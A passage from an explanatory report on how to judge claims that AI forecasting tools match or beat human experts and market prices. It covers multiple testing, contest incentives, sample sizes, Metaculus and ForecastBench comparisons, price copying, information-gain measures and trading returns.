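Dominus estimated the p-values from 2,000 random resamples, which cannot give a value below 0.0005. A single outstanding entry could therefore never have passed. But Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is well above that minimum, so more resamples would be unlikely to make it pass.

An analyst who had planned from the start to test only Cassi and the superforecasters would not have to correct for the other 525 entries. The Bonferroni threshold for two tests is 0.025, and both p-values fall below it. Dominus considers this a fair way to read the results because the Forecasting Research Institute had publicly named Cassi, and Good Judgment had publicly named the superforecasters, before the analysis.

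That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom Good Judgment had selected for their accuracy on earlier questions. The institute singled out Cassi because Cassi had already overtaken the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. If luck on those questions helped Cassi reach the top in July, the same luck also helped it in Dominus's August test. A clean test of Cassi would use only questions whose outcomes were still unknown when the institute singled it out.

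### Contests that reward only the winner

A prize for first place can also change what forecasters report, even under a proper scoring rule, because a contestant may care only about beating the others.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict the same event. The first believes its probability is 80%, and the second believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 20% chance by the first forecaster's own estimate. If the first reports 95% instead, that forecaster wins if the event happens, which has an 80% chance by the same estimate. The lie worsens the first forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples the chance of winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler,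 2007) shows more generally that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

The temptation is greater when one event affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a tool in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A tool built to give honest probabilities averages over both possible results, but one built to top the leaderboard should pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

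They simplify the problem to coin tosses. A hidden fair coin stands for the election and determines whether every later toss has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has an expected log loss of 0.69 per toss. A forecaster who always says 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.64 if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.87 if it doesn't. This gamble is worse on average, at 0.75, but over many tosses the gambler beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If another contestant always says 1/3, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win.

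A developer who can enter two variants can have them bet on opposite outcomes and advertise whichever scores better. Since one variant does well when the other does badly, choosing between them inflates the score even more than choosing between independent variants. This can also happen without any intent to gamble. If different developers' models lean towards different election results, those that lean towards the actual result will top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such consistent bets.

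Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had tried to maximize his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each answer. He thought other people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on all those questions than he would have given on each one alone. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded. The eighth-place entrant had admitted on the entry form to being deliberately overconfident, because the organisers had promised glory only to the winner.

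Kupyn was right about something important that others had missed, so his win wasn't just luck. But anyone who planned around his published probabilities would have relied on numbers he didn't fully believe.

An organiser could restore honest forecasting by paying everyone according to their score, but would lose the publicity of one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues look for a way to keep the single prize and still encourage honesty. They first prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

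Their solution is a lottery. Each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others' average. Honest reporting gives the best chance of winning. But nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so with 50 entrants even a perfect forecaster has at most a 4% chance. The lottery also needs a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the unlimited log score.

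A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take a very large number. Suppose one of ten tools has a Brier score 0.02 better than its nine equal rivals. It would need about 160,000 questions to have an expected lead of two standard deviations over any one rival. With ordinary scoring, about 400 questions would be enough if the difference between two tools' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question. In a tournament with a few hundred questions, the lottery would still reward honest forecasts, but it would pick the winner nearly at random.

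### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for hidden attempts is advance registration. Before the questions open, the developer names one main entry, the score it will use and the rival or benchmark it wants to beat. It can still run other variants, but readers know which result to judge it by. The developer has to guess which variant is best, and any improvement made mid-season has to wait until the next season. Someone independent also has to keep the register, because otherwise the developer could register a different main entry in each of several places and report only the best.

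Another remedy is to publish all of a developer's entries, which ForecastBench partly does. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) says that the site publishes each set of forecasts a day after submission, so anyone can save a copy before most of the outcomes are known. But readers can't tell from entry names such as red-lizard and blue-turtle, which some entries have, whether the same team made both.

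If all the variants are public, a statistician can measure how correlated they are and often use a milder correction than Bonferroni's. Publishing them all, however, exposes the developer's failures and lets rivals study its forecasts, and readers still can't tell whether the developer ran other variants privately. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they had and how they fixed the list beforehand, though they warn that a declared number alone proves little.

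Organisers can also limit the number of entries. In a 2024 bot contest, Metaculus allowed only one bot per person or team, and its general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus allowed one prize-eligible bot per user and could inspect the code. As worded, that rule restricts only prizes, so a developer could still enter extra bots and advertise them. Strict limits discourage experiments, and enforcing them takes staff time because colleagues can register separately.

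Even a perfectly enforced limit doesn't stop luck from inflating the overall winner's score. In spring 2026, 111 bots took part, not counting Metaculus's own. If all of them had been equally skilled, with independent luck, the best score would on average have been about 2.5 standard errors better than skill alone would produce.

Repeating the test on new questions removes the advantage of having tried many variants, even if nobody knows how many there were. If 20 variants are equally good, the winner of the first test has a 1 in 20 chance of winning the second, and its second score will, on average, reflect its true skill. Metaculus did something similar within one season when it chose ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros had not answered. This is quick, but a bot that has bet on the right election result can gain on both sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore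 recommend testing in separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different outcomes, so that any one election is uncertain in only one period.

The contest that Kupyn won shows how much results can change in a second period. Of the 15 top scorers in 2022, five entered again the next year. On average they reached the 88th percentile, or about 395th place among some 3,300 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Scott Alexander concludes there that most winners are at about the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest to luck. Five volunteers are too few for a precise estimate, but their drop is consistent with luck having helped them the first time. For an AI tool, a second period adds months to the test, and the developer may have replaced the tool before the test ends.

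## Testing whether a lead over rivals or experts is real

Even if a developer registers a single entry in advance, reports every result, and finishes ahead of a group of experts, the lead could be luck. Luck can produce a larger lead when there are fewer questions, and the best-known comparisons between AI tools and experts have too few questions to detect the small differences that people argue about.

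### How many questions a claim needs

The most efficient way to compare two forecasters is to score them on the same questions and take the difference on each one, because this removes much of the luck they share. Suppose each forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.82. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.82)), or 0.15.

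A test has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ true difference)².

An observed lead has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For four results in five to reach that threshold, the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. If the true difference in Brier score is 0.02 and the standard deviation of the per-question differences is 0.15, this requires about 440 questions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it requires about 785.

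Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The AIA Forecaster led the superforecasters by 0.0034 in its first backtest, on 498 forecasts. If the standard deviation was 0.15, a test would need about 15,000 questions to reliably detect a true lead of that size.

Using different questions for each forecaster also requires many more questions. In the example above, each forecaster would have to answer about 2,450, instead of all answering the same 440.

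A small test is also likely to exaggerate any difference it detects. With 50 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.021, so an observed lead must exceed 0.04 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.02, the test has about a 16% chance of detecting it, and when it does, the published lead will be at least twice the real one.

### Questions with related outcomes

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but a single election or war can decide many of them. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences in score within a group have correlation ρ, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8:

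| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 1,770 | 4,940 |
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 19,780 |

Adding questions about the same event soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.2, ten related questions are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five. To detect a difference of 0.02, a customer therefore needs questions on at least about 90 unrelated events. An analyst can allow for this correlation when calculating the margin of error by resampling all the questions about an event together, instead of one at a time.

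### Six seasons of Pros against bots

Metaculus has compared its Pros with bots in six seasons, on questions both sides answered. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. If the Pros gave the outcome of a yes-or-no question 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

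| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The design changed between seasons. In the last quarter of 2024, the bot "team" was a single bot, according to Metaculus's report on that season. Both 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. In 2025, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were harder for the bots. The Pros may also have improved. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. The intervals are so wide that the apparent decline from 2024 to mid-2025 could be noise, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout.

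The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck. The score rose by 18.8 points, which is about four times the standard error of the change (about 4.7, calculated from the two intervals). Part of the rise could still come from a different mix of questions.

The spring comparison used 99 questions. The Pros scored better on 64% of them, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 100 seasons, so an analyst who counted wins could report a clear victory for the Pros. The average score is the better measure for a customer who cares about the size of errors, but somebody has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

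For the summer season, Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead of 0.26 points. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The gap was smaller than in spring, but the estimate was less precise. The change between the two seasons was not significant either (p = 0.784).

### Why a non-significant gap does not prove equality

A p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would be very common. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The summer interval includes both a Pro lead of 6 points and a bot lead of nearly the same size.

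The spring season had an 80% chance of detecting a Pro lead only if the true lead was at least about 5 points. Detecting a true lead of 1.25 points with the same power would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 such seasons. A test with few questions will therefore usually find "no significant difference", even when there is one. This helps a developer who wants to announce parity with experts, but announcing a victory over them requires a large test.

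Someone who wants evidence of equality can instead run an equivalence test, deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. Usually, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within that margin. Suppose a newsroom doesn't mind a difference of up to 5 points, which is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 67%. The spring interval, about −4.3 to 1.8, passes. The summer interval, about −5.6 to 5.0, narrowly fails, even though the observed gap was smaller. With a margin of 4 points, both seasons fail. These margins are only illustrations, because anyone who already knows the intervals can pick a margin that gives the answer they want.

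Equivalence tests need many questions too. If two forecasters are equally accurate and the paired difference in their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, a test needs about 480 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that their average scores are within 0.02 of each other. Showing that they are within 0.01 takes about 1,930.

### The September 2026 Metaculus Cup

The result that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from a much smaller test, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Alexander reports that in July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season, so the win was a mild surprise.

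A season has only about fifty questions. Suppose a bot's true Brier score is 0.02 better than a particular human rival's, and the difference varies as in the examples above. Over fifty independent questions, the bot has an 83% chance of finishing ahead. That chance is 50% if the two are equally good and 17% if the bot is worse by 0.02. Finishing ahead of that rival is therefore only weak evidence that the bot is better.

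The margins at the top were also small. In the August 20 standings that de Neufville reproduces, the bot laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI had 557 and 533. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the leading Pro's peer score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 32 points. If Cup scores vary as much, luck alone would give a fifty-question total a standard deviation of about 230 points, which is more than the 128 points between first and fifth place.

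Rankings also changed a lot between seasons. Alexander found that only two people and two bots from the top ten in the spring 2026 Cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The second place for an AI may also add less evidence than it seems to, because bots built on similar models can be lucky on the same questions.

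The bots' progress over several seasons is more persuasive than the September 2025 result alone. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) reports that the best bot came 25th in June 2025 and that another came eighth out of 549 that September. Bots then came third in spring 2026 and first that summer. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, although the best bot's place also improves when more good bots enter. Wilson urged caution about the 2025 result because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs. The 2026 win supports the claim that AI tools can compete with strong human forecasters, but it doesn't show that they are better than the best human forecasters.

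### The ForecastBench parity dispute

ForecastBench has far more questions than the Cup, but its human forecasts date from 2024. At the start of 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI entries by 0.017 in difficulty-adjusted Brier score. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

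In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters, because several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed amount if the AI were equally accurate. Cassi was about a quarter of a standard error behind, and the other three were about one standard error behind. For the Google entry, the data are roughly compatible with anything from a superforecaster lead of three standard errors to an AI lead of nearly one.

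The institute also had more direct evidence of progress from a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. On it, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, up from only one shortly before. The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The p-values alone don't support even the claim "likely reached parity", because they show only that no difference was detected.

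The human forecasts limit the precision of the comparison. The superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, so their scores cannot be paired by question to reduce noise. Dominus's p-value for the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market price implies a standard error of about 0.008. Testing an AI on more questions does not reduce that error, so even an AI with an unlimited record would have to differ from the superforecasters by about 0.016 on market questions for the difference to be significant. Only new superforecaster forecasts, or outcomes for their remaining 2024 questions, can make the comparison more precise.

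Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those people had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cited randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier research programme, in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

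The age of the baseline matters if superforecasters have improved since 2024, for example by using AI, or if the adjustment fails to account for how the questions have changed. The lack of discussion means the benchmark probably underestimates what a superforecaster team can do. The lack of updating is a weaker objection to the scores themselves, because an AI's entry in a ForecastBench round is also scored as of one date. But it means a customer can't use the benchmark to judge whether people or AI would be better at following a crisis from week to week.

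Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was already an overstatement, since their lead in Q4 2024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The claim became outdated on September 2, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

A claim that a cheap AI tool is as good as superforecasters threatens Good Judgment's business, which is a reason to check the company's evidence, particularly the unpublished comparisons from its client work. The company does use AI for tasks from question writing to reports, though it always keeps people involved in client forecasts, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Readers don't have to trust the company to accept its main point about the 2024 baseline, because the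 institute makes the same point in its own caveats.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and current models answer the same questions at the same time, the comparison will no longer depend on a two-year extrapolation, and comparing their scores question by question will make it more precise. Good Judgment argued in advance that the results of another round like the last one would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions of various lengths and formats, with everything shown on an open dashboard. That would be a better test for most customers, but the organizers would have to pay experts for months and would still need hundreds of questions on separate events to detect a difference of 0.02.

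### Which humans to compare with

"Human-level" can mean as good as one expert, the median forecast of a group, a team that discusses its forecasts, or experts who use AI. The difference between these standards can be larger than the lead in dispute. If an event has a 75% chance and two experts say 60% and 90%, each expert's error adds 0.0225 to their expected Brier score, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right. Averaging therefore improves the expected score by 0.0225, which is more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters led AI at the beginning of 2026.

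A reader of Bastani and colleagues objected that comparing one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair. Good Judgment considers the same baseline too weak because the crowd did not work as a team. Both objections can be right, because a tool that equals the median is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone but may still be worse than a good team.

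Combining forecasts helps bots as well. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the result worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie between the two teams of ten is evidence of what the best AI tools can achieve together, so a customer who buys one tool should look at that tool's own score.

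Individual rankings in the same seasons favoured the Pros more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, although the leading bots' intervals overlapped with theirs. In summer, four Pros ranked above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck affects individual rankings more as the number of entrants grows.

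A weak reference group can make any tool look impressive. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots finished 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in the top 7%, but it ranked 37th of 51 among active forecasters. On ForecastBench, the general public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within about a year, so by October 2025 beating the public was no longer remarkable.

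Experts who work without AI are also getting harder to find. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. A tool that ties with these experts has achieved more than one that tied with the superforecasters of 2024, but the tie doesn't show how much the experts themselves contribute to their forecasts.

A public agency with its own analysts can compare them with the tool directly. For each question, an analyst records one forecast before seeing the tool's answer and a final forecast after reading it. The agency scores both alongside the tool's forecast. If analysts usually change the tool's forecast only slightly, the differences between their final scores and the tool's will vary little, which makes a consistent improvement easier to detect. If those differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 200 independent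 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.01.

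## Measuring what a tool adds to the public price

A tool can score as well as experts without knowing anything that the public doesn't. If a prediction market prices a ceasefire at 30 cents on the dollar, a tool can submit 30% and get the same score as the market, which is usually good. On 3,175 resolved market questions from ForecastBench, the market price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077. But a newsroom can look up the price itself, so a tool that only repeats it adds nothing.

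### Evidence of copying

Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5, the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, stayed very close to the market prices it was shown. It ranked ahead of several newer models, but its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Its median distance from the price was half a percentage point, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The price shown is typically ten days old when forecasts are due, so GPT-4.5 would have done better by copying a current one.

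Copying prices also hid progress. The best market scores improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the leaderboard where models saw prices, and by 0.036 where models had no prices to copy.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the public price shown and once without it. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs. Without the price, the models' median score on the Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. With the price, it was 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts less accurate on average.

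A high correlation with the price doesn't prove that a tool copied it. Many market questions have near-certain prices, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. The superforecasters were also shown the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was about right. A customer needs to know whether a tool's forecasts are more accurate than the price when the two differ.

### The price-copying baseline

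ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment already measures market forecasts against the due-date price, so a tool that submitted that price would have an adjusted score of zero. Converting the score to the Brier Index adds back the average difficulty of the question pool, which is the price's own Brier score, C. This gives

price-copying baseline = (1 − √C) × 100.

On August 11, 2026, C was 0.0769 for the due-date price, which gives a baseline of 72.3. The baseline is lower for tools that relied on the older shown price, because that price's Brier score was 0.0076 worse on the questions for which Dominus had both prices. Adding this difference raises C to 0.0845 and gives a baseline of 70.9. The superforecasters had an index of 75.6 and Cassi AI's best entry had 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored 70.9 or less.

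The baseline drifts along with the index. The due-date version was 76.3 in April.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested against the market, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's entry came closest, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), followed by the superforecasters' median forecast, which was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035).

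This analysis is a forum post with public code. In the benchmark's documentation, Bastani and colleagues confirm the post's main premises, that ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's Brier score and that the price shown is usually ten days old.

However, the post claims that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the due-date price, which was more recent and more accurate. Some of the entries may have matched the price they saw. The due-date price is still a reasonable standard for a tool that can search the web, because such a tool could have looked it up. The entries also date back to 2024 and include many models that developers have since replaced, so the count is weak evidence about the best tools of late 2026.

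### Why a less accurate tool can still help

A tool can trail the market and still be worth paying for. Suppose that a market price differs from the true probability by about 10 percentage points, so its error variance (the average squared error) is 0.010. A tool's forecasts are off by about 15 points, for a variance of 0.0225. If neither errs in a consistent direction and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each forecast by the inverse of its variance. The price gets 69% of the weight and the tool 31%, and the combined error variance is

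1 ÷ (1/0.010 + 1/0.0225) = 0.0069.

The tool is much worse than the price, but combining the two removes almost a third of the price's error. A tool that copies the price scores better alone, but any weighted average of the two equals the price, so the variance stays at 0.010.

The benefit depends heavily on how independent the tool's errors are of the traders' errors. If the tool uses the same news as the traders and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best combination has a variance of 0.0096, hardly better than the price alone. At a correlation of two thirds, the best weight for this tool is zero. A customer who already has the price should therefore prefer a tool that makes different mistakes, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

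### Three ways to measure the contribution

An obvious approach is to subtract the tool's score from the price's and rank tools by the difference. On a common set of questions, this gives exactly the same ranking as the ordinary Brier score. For question i, let qᵢ be the price, pᵢ the tool's forecast and yᵢ the outcome. Over n questions, the tool's average advantage is

(1/n) Σ [(qᵢ − yᵢ)² − (pᵢ − yᵢ)²] = price's Brier score − tool's Brier score.

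The price's Brier score is the same for every tool, so the tool with the lowest Brier score always has the largest advantage over the price. Subtracting a tool's score from the price's shows whether the tool beat the market, but it can't distinguish a tool that copies the price well from one that has information of its own.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, in which all 130 model entries did worse than the market price. GPT-4o came closest to matching the market's accuracy, with a Brier score 0.030 worse than that of the price it had received in its prompt. Of the top 15 entries by this measure, 14 had received the price.

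A regression can also predict the outcomes from both the price and the tool's forecast. If the tool gets a positive weight, its forecasts seem to contain information the price lacks. But when a forecast closely follows the price, a weight of one half on each fits the data almost as well as a weight of 1 on the price, so small chance variations in the data determine the estimated weights. Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random, estimated the weights on each half, and compared the two resulting rankings of the models. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

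The more reliable approach is to ask how much the fit improves when the tool's forecast joins the price. The analyst fits one model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses the price and the forecast, and calculates

gain = (log-likelihood with both − log-likelihood with the price alone) ÷ n.

The log-likelihood is a model's total log score, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the combined model typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 9% higher in relative terms, for example 65% instead of 60%. A tool that exactly copies the public price has a gain of zero, because its forecast adds no information. The gain depends only on the total fit, so it doesn't matter how the regression divides the weight between two similar forecasts.

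The estimated gain is slightly too high because even random numbers improve the fit. If the tool adds nothing, 2n times the gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. A useless tool's expected gain is therefore about 1/(2n), or 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28. The analyst should subtract this amount, especially when comparing forecasters who answered different numbers of questions.

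Even after this correction, the gain measured on a few hundred questions is too noisy to rank individual tools. In the worked example, the useful tool would add only about 0.006 nats on events near 50%, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 630 independent questions. Overconfidence may not reduce the gain, because the regression can shrink exaggerated forecasts, so a customer who plans to use the tool's numbers directly still needs its ordinary scores.

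### What models and superforecasters added

Vaticinus Research applied this measure to about 371,000 resolved market forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. After correction for the bias, the models added an average of 0.0012 nats to the price they were shown. The estimate did not rise over the two years, although the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. Giving models the price improved the Brier score in all 17 model families that the institute ran both ways, but their gain over the price stayed close to zero.

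The 23 superforecasters with enough answers added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much. They had answered different questions from the models, so Vaticinus Research also compared the groups on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters led by 0.087 nats on those questions, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

The ratio of 75 is much less certain than it looks. It comes from a single round, in July 2024, and the market price was inaccurate on the questions the superforecasters answered. In the preprint, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, compared with 0.087 for the superforecasters' median forecast. In Dominus's analysis of nearly the same questions, the more recent due-date price scored 0.100 and the superforecasters 0.083, so their lead was less than half as large. Some of what they added may therefore have been news from the ten days after the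 institute recorded the shown price.

The preprint mostly measures models with a standard prompt, not full forecasting tools. Entries from outside developers, which often search the web, added an average of 0.0040 nats, but the average is almost nothing without their best round. The claim that a tool needs its own research to add information is therefore only a hypothesis in the preprint, which was written by people who also build forecasting systems. The results also apply only to questions with a good public price, so they don't show how well models forecast without one.

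### Evidence that tools can add something

The AIA Forecaster, which does its own web research, gives some support to that hypothesis. Alur and colleagues tested it on ForecastBench market questions where the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. The tool scored 0.085 without seeing the price and 0.075 with it. The same system without search scored 0.116, and seeing the price only improved that to 0.103. Search therefore added information that the price did not contain, unless leakage produced some of the gain.

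Alur and colleagues also combined the tool's forecasts with the price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, did the same for "mention markets", where traders bet on whether a company will use a certain word in its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 the price, recent news and the transcript of the previous call, and took a weighted average of its forecast (30%) and the price (70%).

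| Questions | Price's Brier score | Tool's Brier score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.1, mention markets | 0.1402 | 0.1470 | 0.1392 |

The heavily traded markets resemble the worked example. The tool was clearly worse than the price, but the best combination gave the tool a weight of about a third (95% interval 12% to 47%) and was more accurate than either alone. On the ForecastBench markets, adding the price to the tool's forecast did not help, but the tool's score there matches that of the version given the price, so its forecast already reflected that information.

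The gain in mention markets was only 0.001. The 856 questions came from 70 earnings calls, so they amount to far fewer than 856 independent tests, and the gain could easily be luck. When the model and the price favoured different outcomes, the model had the better score in 22 of 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of 32 where it was outside that range.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern without showing models the price. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, at five points in each market's life. Claude Opus 4.5 had 17% less squared error than the market price just after a market opened, but 83% more just before it closed. Claude had 30% less error than the market price when that price was within ten points of 50%, but 69% more when it was within ten points of 0% or 100%. Across all the forecasts, no model beat the market price,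 and neither did the average of any two models.

This was another backtest with date-limited search, so leaked outcomes could explain part of the success on uncertain markets, where a leak helps most. Leaks can't easily explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 also beat the opening price without search, and the markets resolved after the models' stated training cutoffs. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

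Models do best against young or uncertain markets, perhaps because few traders have studied the question yet. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) likewise finds that a model's useful corrections shrink as more people trade or forecast. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) gives examples of what a model can detect before traders do. One model combined same-day reports about where the quarterback Kirk Cousins would play next. Another detected that prices for different amounts of January rain in Dallas were inconsistent with each other. These are selected successes, but they show how a tool could add information using only public sources.

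Giving a model both the price and the news doesn't guarantee a better forecast than the price alone. In Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi markets, models received the same news summaries and current prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187 on 1,367 events, each with a margin of error of 0.006. On a subset of 100 events, models that saw only the market data did almost as well on average as those that also had the news.

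The strongest live evidence against pure copying comes from Metaculus, where the bots and the Pros nearly tied in spring 2026. The Pros' forecasts were hidden from the bots, so the bots can't have copied them, although they could have used a public market on the same event if there was one. The result also doesn't show whether the bots would improve the Pros' forecast. An analyst could test that by using the Pros' probability in place of the market price and calculating how much the log-likelihood rises when the bots' probability is added.

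### Trading returns as evidence

Trading seems to solve the copying problem, since a trader who always agrees with the price has no reason to bet and would only pay fees. Steady profits after costs, over many unrelated bets, are good evidence that a system found mispriced contracts. But a return also depends on which bets the system makes and how much it stakes on each.

Yang and colleagues show that a better forecaster can lose money while a worse one profits. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and a contract on it costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45%, bets against the event, and expects to lose 10 cents per contract. Another says 90%, bets on it, and expects to gain 10 cents. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.26 against 0.33, where lower is better) but loses money because its forecast is below the market price and the true chance is above it.

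In *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same archived forecasts produced very different returns under different betting rules. Staking $10 on every apparently profitable contract lost 10.7%. Staking more where the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%. A rule that also filtered out risky trades and limited the stakes gained 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%, so the gain under the third rule was not evidence that the probabilities were good. The live account had made $53.92 on 20 predictions, too few to learn much from.

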